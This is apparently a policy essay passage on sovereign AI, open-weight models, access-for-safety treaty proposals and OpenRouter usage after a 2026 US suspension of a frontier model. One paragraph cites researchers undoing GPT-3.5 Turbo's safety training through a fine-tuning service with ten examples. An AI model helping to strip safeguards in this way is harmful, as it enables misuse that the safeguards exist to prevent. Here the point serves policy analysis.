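The June directive gave advocates of wide availability their best evidence. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, is a memo based on a workshop held five days after the directive. It reports that the main reaction abroad was concern about an American "kill switch", although the episode had also drawn attention to dangerous capabilities. Mark Surman of Mozilla wrote in Fortune (2026) that the suspension had unnerved governments and companies around the world.

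Some of the most vocal advocates had a commercial interest. The Chinese developer Z.ai said that frontier intelligence "should not belong to only a few people" or be subject to sudden withdrawal. It had just released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and Gordon reports that its shares rose by more than 30% that Monday. Sung Kim, who founded the South Korean AI company Upstage, called AI a "strategic national asset" and wanted the country to become as self-reliant as it could. South Korea was then running a state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models. Writing for Access Now, a digital-rights group with no model to sell, Giandana Gigena (2026) presents openness as a path to long-term independence in *Openness in AI development*, and is concerned with people's control over AI as well as governments'.

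Switzerland trained its Apertus model from scratch, and the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents. According to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), the adapted model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout, although Apertus is well below the frontier in general. The canton now has a good tool that it can keep. But it could have downloaded and adapted Llama Scout instead, so the example is better evidence for holding a copy of a model than for building one.

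A simple calculation shows why that distinction matters. Suppose losing a foreign closed model would cost a ministry 100 million, and p is the chance of losing it in a given year. The ministry could do one of three things:

- It could rely on the foreign model alone, at an expected loss of 100p million a year.
- It could keep a downloaded model in reserve for 1 million a year. If this reduced the damage from a cut-off to 20 million, the expected cost would be 1 + 20p million.
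- It could replace the foreign model with a national one that costs an extra 10 million a year and cannot be cut off.

The reserve is worth paying for once p exceeds 1.25%, and the national model beats it only if p exceeds 45%. These figures are invented, but the reserve will usually look good where a downloaded model can do most of the job. It looks worse if the ministry needs abilities that no open model has, or works in a language that every foreign model handles badly.

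The argument would be weaker if governments had a credible guarantee of continued access, or if national systems were found to fail more often than foreign providers withdraw. For now, American export policy gives governments some reason to worry. Carnegie lists "a lever to deny adversaries access" among the advantages of spreading American AI, but in June Washington cut off its allies as well. CNAS tells American officials that no country, including the closest allies, will accept complete dependence on American technology.

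### China's offer

China presents its open models as a matter of fairness. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative called for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi asked how the world could achieve "AI for all when the divide keeps widening" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) reports that he also warned of "new historical injustices" and promised to provide AI as an "international public good". Chinese state media have described American technology controls as an "AI Iron Curtain".

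China made its offer more specific in September, at a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in New Delhi. Raj (2026), in *Xi proposes open-source AI, manufacturing push*, lists an open-source AI community with joint work on language models and specialised training, a cloud platform for teaching digital skills, help with building smart factories, and an alliance for training engineers. China has also launched an international organisation for AI cooperation, based in Shanghai. In principle, these plans answer a common complaint about open weights, that a free model is of little use to people who lack the skills to run it.

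The offer also serves China's interests. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) argues that Beijing wants to dominate through adoption, since the leading AI power may not be the one with the strongest model. The Atlantic Council sees China's agreements with developing countries, including a 2024 declaration with 53 African nations, as a way to spread its own model of AI governance. China probably has a practical motive too. In 2025, Carnegie judged that China could not make enough advanced AI chips for its own needs, let alone for export. A Chinese company that publishes its weights can reach users abroad without supplying the chips, because those users run the model on chips from other suppliers.

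The offer can still be good for those who accept it. Indian manufacturers also made money from generic HIV medicines, and patients still got them for less. Carnegie raises the more specific worry that Chinese models might be subtly biased in China's favor, and that the bias could persist in downloaded copies. Users can retrain a downloaded model to remove a bias, but only if they notice it.

### Chips, electricity and skills

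Open weights are useful only to people with access to hardware that can run them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models, has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each parameter takes one byte, the model needs 2,800 gigabytes of memory. An Nvidia H200 chip holds about 140 gigabytes, so a user needs 20 chips just to load the model, or 10 if the weights are compressed to half that size. A model with 70 billion parameters fits on one H200.

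Few African developers have even one such chip. The Brookings essay cites a survey of data scientists on the African platform Zindi, in which 1% had a graphics processor (the type of chip that AI models usually run on) on site and 4% paid for one in the cloud. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or free online tools with frustrating limits. Only about half the people in sub-Saharan Africa had electricity in 2022, and the region's countries averaged 87 blackouts a year.

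Cheap electricity would not solve the problem. In the World Bank paper *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, Lokshin (2026) models the cost of AI computing in 85 countries and finds that it varies by only 12% to 20%. Chips account for most of the cost, and everyone buys them at world prices. Small differences in borrowing costs or in buyers' trust can therefore cancel out the benefit of cheap electricity.

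Advocates of openness have two reasonable replies. Users can rent machines, and if several companies host the same open model, a user who has a dispute with one can switch to another. Users can also choose smaller models. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends affordable "small AI" for particular tasks and local languages, and Sunflower's developer chose Gemma partly because it needs less computing power. These replies support using open models for translation or farming advice, but they are much weaker for finding flaws in a power grid's software, where a small model may miss flaws that an attacker's larger model finds.

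National data centres do not remove the dependence on chips either. Nvidia is involved in 45% of the government-backed infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks. India will have a more modest kind of control over the supercomputer it agreed on with the United Arab Emirates in February 2026. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) reports that the machine will use Emirati funding and American chips, but will operate under Indian rules that keep the data in India.

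### Depending on the next release

A country that builds on Qwen still relies on Alibaba for the next version. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns Europeans that uncritical use of Chinese open-weight models "simply substitutes one dependency for another". New releases could stop because it is harder to make money from a model that anyone can download, or because the Chinese government orders it. *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Beijing was considering curbs on China's own models while Xi was promoting open-source AI to the BRICS countries.

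American and European developers are no more certain to keep publishing. The Brookings essay notes that OpenAI retreated from its early openness and that the French company Mistral followed in 2024. Carnegie reported in 2025 that Meta was considering the same move. Meta's Llama is the most common foundation for national models.

This is still a milder dependence than renting a closed model. If Alibaba stopped publishing, Sunflower would keep working, and its developer has already shown that it can use a competitor's model instead. The existing copy would fall behind at a speed that depends on the job. A translation tool might stay useful for years, but a bank using an old model to find software flaws could be outmatched within months. Users also need the skill to change models, and *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) points out that downloading a model does not provide that skill.

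### Models that nobody can recall

The same permanence means that criminals could keep using a published model even if testers later discover that it can help someone make a weapon. People abuse closed models too, as Mozilla replies, but a closed model's provider can still intervene.

A better answer is to publish the most capable models later, after outside testing and after defenders have used them to fix what they can. This is close to Toner's adaptation buffer and has the same weakness in biology. It would weaken the autonomy argument little, since tax offices and clinics can usually manage with a model some months old. But the capability that a health ministry considers good enough also rises every year, and models at that level may eventually have abilities that nobody should publish, a problem to which those who want every model released have no good answer.

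### The cost of a national model

South Korea's A.X K1, a model with 519 billion parameters, is one example of what training from scratch costs. According to CNAS, the main training run took about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 H200 chips, which is 1.8 to 2.7 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost $5 million to $8 million, excluding salaries, data, failed experiments and serving users. The University of Cape Town's new computing centre for African researchers has an infrastructure grant of about $4.2 million, less than the low end of that estimate. By contrast, Abu Dhabi's government cloud has a budget of $3.54 billion.

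The ten largest spenders account for about 90% of the investment that governments have disclosed, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. Poorer governments have far less to spare. Addis Fortune reports that wages and debt service take up to 80% of public spending in many developing economies. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* argues that high public debt leaves little room for expensive AI industrial policies, and that governments often measure the full budget cost of these policies poorly. It recommends that governments help businesses use AI instead. Attracting foreign investors can also be costly. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* warns that generous incentives for cloud companies and data centres may leave the public with much of the risk and the companies with much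 of the return.

Many governments are building their own models anyway. CNAS counts 21 government-backed models built from scratch, more than double the number at the end of 2024, and attributes the growth to fear of being cut off. It says all of them lag far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, making them less than a fortieth the size of Kimi K3. A small model can still be useful, as Ticino found, but it will not replace Mythos.

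Adapting a foreign open-weight model costs far less than training a new one, and most national projects that disclose their base model have taken this approach. It is usually the better option for an indebted government that fears another June directive. But an adapted model still needs engineers and computing time every year, and Stanford's workshop found that many national AI plans lack clear funding and technical expertise.

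## The case for exchanging access for safety commitments

A government that cannot afford its own model could also bargain for access to someone else's. Several researchers propose that countries accept limits on dangerous AI development or use in return for dependable access to advanced models, computing power or a share of the revenue from AI. Supporters of this exchange agree with defenders of restriction that some capabilities should not spread freely, and with advocates of openness that excluded countries have a real grievance.

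### What each side would promise

The usual name for the access half of the exchange is benefit sharing. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, define it as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. They describe three kinds of motive:

- **Economic:** Supporters want faster growth in poorer countries and help for workers whose jobs AI takes over.
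- **Self-determination:** Supporters want poorer countries to be able to develop, adopt and regulate technology on their own terms.
- **Geopolitical:** A leading state can use access to win allies, sell its products, spread safety standards or give other states less reason to race.

These motives can conflict. If a country gets cheap AI on condition that it uses only the provider's cloud, the provider gains a loyal customer and the country loses some independence. The effect of access on racing is also uncertain. A state that expects a dependable share of AI's benefits has less reason to race, but technology that narrows the gap might convince it that it can win.

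O'Keefe (2024) proposes a coalition based on this exchange in *Chips for Peace*, led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate their own frontier developers to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits of safe systems with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use export controls to keep high-risk systems from non-members. The benefits would compensate members for the cost of regulation, and the export controls would stop non-members from undercutting them. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and models. Unlike MIRI's plan, O'Keefe's would let frontier development continue under common standards.

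*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". Under this definition, giving every country an unrestricted hacking model would not count as benefit sharing. The framework combines redistribution of economic gains, transfer of technology and skills, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) lists practical measures from a workshop that informed the framework, including public hubs that host multilingual models and hand out computing credits, and patent pools like those that widened access to medicines.

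Daniel Stauffacher of the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva made the strongest claim for the exchange in July 2026. His paper *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) argues that no binding agreement on extreme risks will win broad support unless it includes access. The binding rules would cover only loss of control over the most advanced systems and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. Countries would regulate everything else as they liked, much as they kept control of most banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis but agreed on common standards for banks whose failure could endanger the whole system. In return for accepting the binding rules, countries would get shared regional computing centres, publicly funded open models and help with adapting open models. Stauffacher wants this access to be "real, funded, and early", because many developing countries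 think the nuclear non-proliferation treaty never delivered the peaceful technology it promised. The nuclear comparison makes the claim plausible, but it cannot show how many governments would refuse an AI treaty without access.

### Four things a provider could share

| What the provider shares | Value to the recipient | Added misuse risk | Can the provider withdraw it? | Is the promise believable? |
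|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a hosted model | High if the model is better than anything on open sale | Lowest for a given model, since the provider can monitor and filter | Yes, within hours | Weakly |
| Model weights | High for users with chips and engineers | Highest for a given model, since users can remove safeguards | No | Yes for weights already delivered, weakly for later versions |
| Computing power | High for users with engineers and data | Moderate, and easier to check in a rented cloud than on delivered chips | Rented machines yes, delivered chips no | Weakly for rented machines, better for chips |
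| Money | Flexible, but it may not buy a restricted model | Low | Only future payments | Yes for money already paid, weakly for pledges |

The value of hosted access depends on what the recipient could get without it. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month, which Dennis and colleagues put at 20% or more of average income in low-income countries. But *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of using a GPT-3.5-level model fell more than 280-fold in under two years, so a discount on an ordinary model may soon be worth little. Guaranteed use of a Mythos-class model would be worth more to a country whose banks cannot buy access to one.

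Hosted access is safest when recipients can only ask the model questions. Many would also want to retrain it for their own languages and laws, which weakens the provider's control. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's retraining service to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with ten examples and for less than $0.20. The model is old, but the experiment shows that keeping weights on a company's servers does not by itself protect a model's safeguards.

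Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks weights are more valuable than hosted access to countries that cannot train their own models, partly because officials can keep sensitive data in the country. Computing power is more flexible, since the same chips can train a model, adapt one or run a hospital's software. But like open weights, it is of little use without engineers and reliable electricity. A cloud provider can check whether a customer seems to be training a high-risk model, which is harder when the customer houses the chips itself.

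Recipients can spend money on clinics as easily as on AI, so they may prefer it to AI access of equal cost. Dennis and colleagues discuss a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold. A public fund could also buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. The fund's payments would tend to rise with the industry's profits, and so perhaps with the disruption AI causes.

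Such promises have a poor record. In 2023 only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and assigned the excess to a non-profit, but by the time Dennis and colleagues wrote, it was reportedly planning to abandon that model. The UN is trying again, and according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres said in July that he would soon present recommendations for a Global Fund for AI. By then, more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN-supported network to build AI skills.

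### Why the safest offers are hard to trust

A provider that can cut off a criminal's access to a model can also break its promise of access to a country that has done nothing wrong. It can do neither once it has delivered the weights. Recipients therefore have the most reason to doubt offers of access that the provider can revoke, which are also the safest offers to make.

Exchanging access for safety commitments carries risks for both providers and recipients. O'Keefe worries that a country could join, receive chips and model weights, and then leave with them. Dennis and colleagues worry that a country could rebuild its public services around a foreign model and then lose access to it, which could leave the country more vulnerable than if it had never signed the agreement.

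The June directive gave recipients a reason for caution. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) treats the directive as a reminder of how far foreign access depends on the US government. The countries that lost access to Mythos had not signed a safety agreement in return for it, so Washington did not break a bargain of the kind proposed here, but the directive showed how quickly it could break one.

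Combining permanent and revocable benefits would give countries a reason to join and a reason to keep complying. Suppose joining costs a country $30 million at the start, for inspectors and a cancelled national project, and $2 million a year afterwards. If hosted access is worth $10 million a year, the country gains $8 million a year and needs almost four years of uninterrupted access to recover its initial cost. If it also receives $30 million on signing, it recovers that cost immediately and still stands to lose $8 million a year by breaking the rules. The permanent benefit should be something the provider can safely give up, such as money, internet cables or an older open model.

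Contracts could also slow the withdrawal of access. *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper from T7, the think-tank group that advises the G7, recommends binding access rights and continuity clauses. A continuity clause might require six months' notice, or the release of an older model's weights to a customer that loses the new one. The clause would have to bind the US government as well as the company, because Anthropic could not have honoured one while obeying the June directive.

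Gomes proposes that chips record and verify what they run, with oversight by an international body similar to the nuclear inspectorate. Countries could then hold model weights themselves while inspectors watched for dangerous uses. If this worked, it would remove much of the conflict between safety and trust. However, the many chips already in use would lack this feature, and Dennis and colleagues think such controls need substantial further research. A recipient might also object to foreign monitoring built into its own data centre.

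None of these measures fully solves the problem that a promise of access is least believable when the recipient needs it most. Winter-Levy uses the term "frontier premium" for the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. Guaranteed access to the best model is worth little when this premium is small. A large premium and fast progress make access much more valuable, but they also give the United States more reason to keep the best models to itself.

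### A country with no frontier developer

A poorer country with a few small data centres and no company near the frontier would give up little by signing a safety treaty. Such a treaty need not stop its businesses from using AI, which is where the Center for Global Development sees the opportunity.

How much a country gives up depends on the treaty's threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals to regulate models trained with more than a set amount of computing. The thresholds range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, while Stauffacher suggests 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup>, combined with a test of the model's abilities. The main training run for South Korea's national model, A.X K1, used roughly 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, if each chip performed about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. That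 is about a thirtieth of Stauffacher's lower figure but three times the 10<sup>24</sup> limit in some other proposals. Most proposals would also revise the threshold as training becomes more efficient, so a country that gives up nothing today might later need permission to train a model for its own language.

A country without AI companies may give up little by signing the treaty, but it can give up even less by staying out, and it still benefits if the treaty prevents a catastrophe. Even if the country does little AI research of its own, the coalition wants it to sign so that developers can't escape the rules by moving their data centres there, and so that the treaty has enough members to be called global. A government with spare electricity and land therefore has more bargaining power than its lack of AI companies suggests.

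That government may hold out for more. If it can have benefits worth $10 million now but sees a 60% chance of getting $20 million next year by refusing, waiting is worth $12 million on average. The coalition could remove this incentive by promising early members any better terms it later gives others. Competition from outside the coalition is harder to deal with. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reported that China made its own offer in June 2026, while the G7 was discussing "trusted partner" access to American models. O'Keefe had anticipated that Chinese technology with fewer conditions might undercut the coalition. If China were also a member, governments would be less able to play the two offers against each other. Stauffacher's rules might make Chinese membership possible, since they depend on what a model can do and would apply equally to American and Chinese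 developers.

A government might also refuse on principle, because it considers it unjust for a few countries to keep the most powerful technology while everyone else promises never to build it. Computing credits do not address that objection. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) question even the word "sharing" because it can hide a relationship of dependence. But a refusal on principle looks much like a demand for better terms, and the coalition may not know which it faces until it improves the offer.

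### Bribes, conditions and votes

Critics could call the exchange a bribe. O'Keefe answers that the benefits compensate countries for the burdens of regulation. This answer is fair when the burden is real and the payment is public, because the country is helping to reduce a danger to everyone. It is weaker when a government gives up nothing and collects money for its vote. Even a fair payment does not make a government believe that the treaty is legitimate, and a government that complies only for the money may stop complying when the payments end.

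Coercion is a more serious worry. Dennis and colleagues describe how a leading state could restrict a technology that companies would otherwise have sold, then offer to relax the restriction in exchange for a deal that mainly protects its own lead. American policy experts have proposed parts of this strategy. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment recommended using chips as leverage for "smart deals with geopolitical swing states". CNAS (2025) advised Washington to support useful AI applications abroad, partly "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute". A recipient that wants its own computing power would have good reason to distrust such help.

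Supporters can reply that conditions are acceptable if they are narrow, published in advance and the same for every member. O'Keefe would limit the common safety standards to catastrophic risks and let recipients choose the kind of help they want. Some help could come without conditions. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting immediately with internet infrastructure and with narrow applications for health or farming, which are hard to misuse. Negotiators should also compare any offer with the access a country had before the restrictions, or they will treat restored access as a gift when the country used to buy it.

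American promises are also weak because a new president can reverse a predecessor's policy, as Trump did with the diffusion rule. A treaty would be harder to abandon than a regulation, but not impossible. Winter-Levy advises middle powers to control something the AI industry needs, so that cutting them off would hurt the United States. Few poorer countries make such a product. India's leverage comes instead from the size of its market, which Wiaterek and Snoeij describe as the largest open market for technology companies and the second-largest for OpenAI. Smaller countries would probably have to bargain as a group.

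*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes a system centred on the UN instead. A UN fund would depend less on one country's elections, so it could keep paying after a change of government in Washington. But the UN owns no frontier models, so it could guarantee money more easily than access to them.

Access also does not give a country a say in the rules. *Voice and Access in AI* recommends strengthening regional bodies to give poorer countries more influence, as well as widening their access to the technology. In a UN sample of seven international AI initiatives, the G7 countries were party to all seven and 118 countries were party to none. Stauffacher wants richer countries to pay for officials from developing countries to take part in negotiations, and a UN scientific panel to review the treaty's threshold. O'Keefe says that recipients should be "in the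 driver's seat" when members decide what benefits to share. Wiaterek and Snoeij doubted in April 2025 that benefit sharing would shift power away from the United States and China, though both later helped write the Adan framework.

The decision to cut off a country's access matters most, and it is probably the one the leading states would least like to share. If members had to vote first, Washington could not repeat the June directive overnight, but it would also have to wait while a hostile intelligence service used the model. As a compromise, providers could suspend individual accounts immediately but would need a vote of the members to cut off a whole country.

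## Whether restrictions move users to open-weight models

A country that does not trust a promise of access can use an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw. The US directive of June 2026 gave a first indication of how many users would switch, because it took a leading closed model off the market for about two and a half weeks but did not restrict open-weight models. Use of Chinese open-weight models had been growing fast since the winter and grew very fast in June, but the weekly figures suggest that the directive caused only a small part of June's growth.

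### What OpenRouter recorded

OpenRouter, an American company, lets customers switch freely among more than 400 AI models through one account and publishes weekly counts of the tokens each model handles. According to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*, Chinese models handled 25 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the last week of June, more than twice as many as at the end of May and 78% more than American models. Nikkei links the surge to the directive, arguing that the risk of sudden suspension led more companies to adopt Chinese models.

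Much of this use was of open-weight models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported in mid-July that the five most used models on OpenRouter, from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, were all Chinese and open-weight. However, OpenRouter's customers use these models by sending requests to a company that runs them, not by downloading them.

OpenRouter's counts exclude requests sent directly to developers such as OpenAI, use through the big cloud platforms, consumer apps, and models that organisations run on their own machines, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). They therefore miss many users, such as a teacher with a ChatGPT subscription or a ministry that runs Qwen in its own data centre. Most of OpenRouter's eight million users are engineers. They have chosen a service built for switching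 between models, so they probably switch more readily than a hospital would.

Counting tokens also exaggerates the importance of cheap models. Suppose a company spends $1,000 a month on output from Anthropic's Fable 5, at $50 per million tokens, and then moves a tenth of that budget to DeepSeek's V4 Pro, at $3.48 per million. The $100 buys 28.7 million DeepSeek tokens, and the remaining $900 buys 18 million Fable tokens, down from 20 million. DeepSeek now supplies 61% of the company's tokens for 10% of its spending.

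OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that, across the platform as a whole, open-weight models handled 73% of tokens in the week of 9 November, but closed models still took nearly three-quarters of spending. Much of the volume comes from AI agents, programs that work through a task in many steps and resend the same files to the model at each step. In October, the average request from an agent carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person.

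Nikkei's headline is about American firms, but its figure of 25 trillion tokens covers customers worldwide. The figures for American firms alone conflict. Park, writing for Forkast, cites a CNBC finding from 7 July that Chinese models' share of these firms' tokens had peaked at 46%. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites Bloomberg's figure of roughly 60% for July and another estimate of 63% for the first week of that month. A commentary in Fortune (2026) reports a record 58% by mid-July. A jump of 17 percentage points within days is unlikely, so the counts probably use different definitions of an American firm or a Chinese model.

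### The lead before the directive

Chinese models had overtaken American ones well before the US government restricted anything. At the start of the year, Chinese models handled less than half as many tokens as American models. By late February, three Chinese models were at the top of the weekly ranking, according to Gülen (2026) in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*. The lead then changed hands several times. Yicai counted 30 consecutive weeks with Chinese models in front up to 22 November, so their unbroken lead began in the week that ended on 3 May, almost six weeks before the directive. American firms had been sending at least 30% of their tokens to Chinese models every week since 8 February.

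Vercel, an American company that hosts websites and apps, saw a similar rise on AI Gateway, its switching service for businesses. Its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that the open-weight share of tokens rose from 11% in April to 29% in June. DeepSeek's share alone rose from under 1% to 22.6%. These figures are monthly, so they don't separate the first twelve days of June from the rest.

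The most useful source for that is *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an unsigned study on the website yage.ai that groups OpenRouter's traffic by developer and week. The first row below adds up the study's figures for its five Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax, Tencent and Z.ai).

| Share of OpenRouter's input tokens | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
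| Five Chinese developers | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
| All traffic, in trillions of tokens | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |

Chinese models' share of traffic barely changed. Their traffic grew from about 16 trillion tokens to 21 trillion, but 3.6 trillion of that increase came between the first and second weeks, and Fable 5 was on sale for part of the second week. Anthropic lost share after the directive, while OpenAI and Google together lost none. If customers had become afraid of American models in general, those two companies should have lost share too.

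The study gives Z.ai a share of zero before the directive, although its own daily figures show Z.ai at about 63 billion tokens a day, or nearly 2% of the total. The eight developers it names account for almost all traffic at the start of June but only 95% at the end. Some of the remaining 5% may belong to Owl Alpha, an anonymous model that ranked fourth in the last full week of June. Its maker turned out to be the Chinese company Meituan, so the Chinese share may have risen slightly after all. But Owl Alpha's users are unlikely to have been seeking a non-American supplier, because they had not been told who made the model.

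Z.ai's daily traffic on OpenRouter allows a sharper test of whether the ban on Fable 5 moved users, because Z.ai's new model, GLM-5.2, did not appear there until days later. *Quantitative Analysis* describes GLM-5.2 as arriving the day after the ban, but Anthropic switched Fable off on the evening of Friday 12 June and GLM-5.2 appeared on OpenRouter on Tuesday 16 June. During the three days in between, Z.ai's older model handled 42, 36 and 50 billion tokens, less than its usual 63 billion. The weekend accounts for part of the dip, but traffic was also below its usual level on Monday. Z.ai's traffic then jumped to 262 billion tokens on Tuesday and 600 billion on Wednesday, when the company published the new model's weights. Losing Fable did not send developers to Z.ai until Z.ai offered a better model, and in the meantime they could still use Anthropic's older models.

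### After Fable 5 came back

Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale on 1 July. Users who had left only because it was unavailable should have returned, which would have lowered the Chinese share. Users who feared another suspension should have stayed away. If users had switched mainly because of price, the return of an expensive model should have made little difference.

*中国AI大模型周调用量领跑全球 占据全球三分之二市场份额* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial site 金融界, puts Chinese models' share of OpenRouter tokens at 63.5% and American models' share at 35.5% for the 28 days to 26 July. That is 1.79 Chinese tokens for every American one, compared with Nikkei's figure of 1.78 for the last week of June, when Fable was switched off. There was no large return to American models, so Fable's absence is unlikely to have been holding up the Chinese share.

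The Chinese newspaper National Business Daily publishes weekly usage totals, and its first report for this period is *中国AI大模型调用量连续九周领跑* (宋, 2026). The newspaper counts only the few models at the top of OpenRouter's ranking, so its totals are lower than Nikkei's.

| Week | Chinese models (trillion tokens) | US models (trillion tokens) | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–28 June | 20.4 | 4.3 | Fable 5 suspended |
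| 29 June–5 July | 23.5 | 4.3 | Fable 5 returns |
| 6–12 July | 27.6 | 6.3 | Tencent offers its new Hy3 free; GPT-5.6 goes on general sale |
| 13–19 July | 36.1 | 7.3 | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 |
| 20–26 July | 33.0 | 2.3 | Only one US model makes the ranking |
| 27 July–2 August | 28.1 | 4.4 | GPT-5.6 Luna enters the ranking after a price cut |

The American figures are nearly useless for judging trends. *14.1倍领先！中国AI大模型周调用量领跑全球* (东方财富网, 2026) reported that American use had fallen by 68% in a week, but most American models had dropped below the cut-off and were no longer counted.

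The Chinese column is more informative. Use of Chinese models grew by 54% in the two weeks after the week of Fable's return, faster than in the last full week of the suspension. A free offer explains much of this growth. 宋 put use of Tencent's Hy3, then free for a limited time, at 6.1 trillion tokens in the week to 12 July. A week later it reached 11.5 trillion, an increase that accounts for nearly two-thirds of that week's rise in the use of Chinese models. National Business Daily warned at the time that use during a free period might not last. By the week to 2 August, when the ranking no longer labelled Hy3 "free", its use was down to 4.8 trillion tokens.

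Commentators most often named GLM-5.2 as a replacement for Fable 5. Its usage kept growing for at least two weeks after the week Fable returned, from 2.6 trillion tokens to 3.7 trillion, then fell to 2.9 trillion once Kimi K3 was available. Users may have stayed with GLM-5.2 because they liked it, because it was cheap, or because they no longer trusted Anthropic's models to stay available, but the token totals do not distinguish between these reasons.

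Traffic also grew for an American open-weight model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which was released on 4 June. It doubled in the week to 12 July and rose another 50% the week after. This growth is easier to explain if users wanted cheap open models than if they wanted Chinese ones.

Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) does not give the share of Fable 5's original teams that returned after its suspension. It reports that the model's daily volume went back almost exactly to its level before the suspension, but that nine in ten of the teams using it in July had not used it before. Vercel concludes that the customers were different. However, Fable 5 had been on sale for only four days in June, so few teams had had time to try it. If 100 teams used it in June and all of them came back in July alongside 900 newcomers, nine in ten would still be new.

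### Price, quality and fear of a cut-off

Fable's output costs about 14 times as much per token as DeepSeek V4 Pro's. The difference in cost per task also depends on how many tokens each model uses. *Quantitative Analysis* gives about 42,000 tokens for a typical GLM-5.2 task, roughly the same as for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, but only 16,000 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A model that costs one-fourteenth as much per token but uses 2.6 times as many tokens would still cost less than a fifth as much per task.

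Users respond to price. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied records from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud and estimated a short-run price elasticity just above one, meaning that a 1% price cut raises use by slightly more than 1%. They also found that open models were 90% cheaper than closed models of the same ability. OpenAI's 80% price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna this summer fits their estimate. According to 每日经济新闻's *中国AI大模型调用量连续十四周领跑* (2026), the model's use in the week to 2 August was 5.6 times the previous week's. With the price at a fifth of its earlier level, that rise implies an elasticity of about 1.07. The model was also new and OpenAI had improved it, so the price cut explains only part of the rise. But the episode suggests that an American company can win users back by charging less.

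Customers who explain their choices mostly cite cost. Brian Armstrong, who runs the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote on 27 June that moving work to GLM and Kimi, along with other measures, had nearly halved the company's AI spending. Curt Meinhold, a technology executive in North Carolina, said that over 90% of users don't need Mythos or Fable (Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Meet the American techies who don’t care where ‘good enough’ AI models*). Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla switched to Kimi K3 for everyday work within days of its release and found it "snappier" than Fable, which he could have used instead.

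Few people were paying for the very best models anyway. Tunguz, in *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, calculates that 84% of OpenRouter's tokens go to models below the state of the art. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, cites data from Ramp, a financial firm that tracks its business customers' spending on AI. After Fable 5 returned, it made up just 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, and Ramp's economist thinks it had reached the limit of what they would pay. Ramp also found that the share of businesses paying for platforms that offer open models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July, but that this had not reduced their spending on OpenAI or Anthropic.

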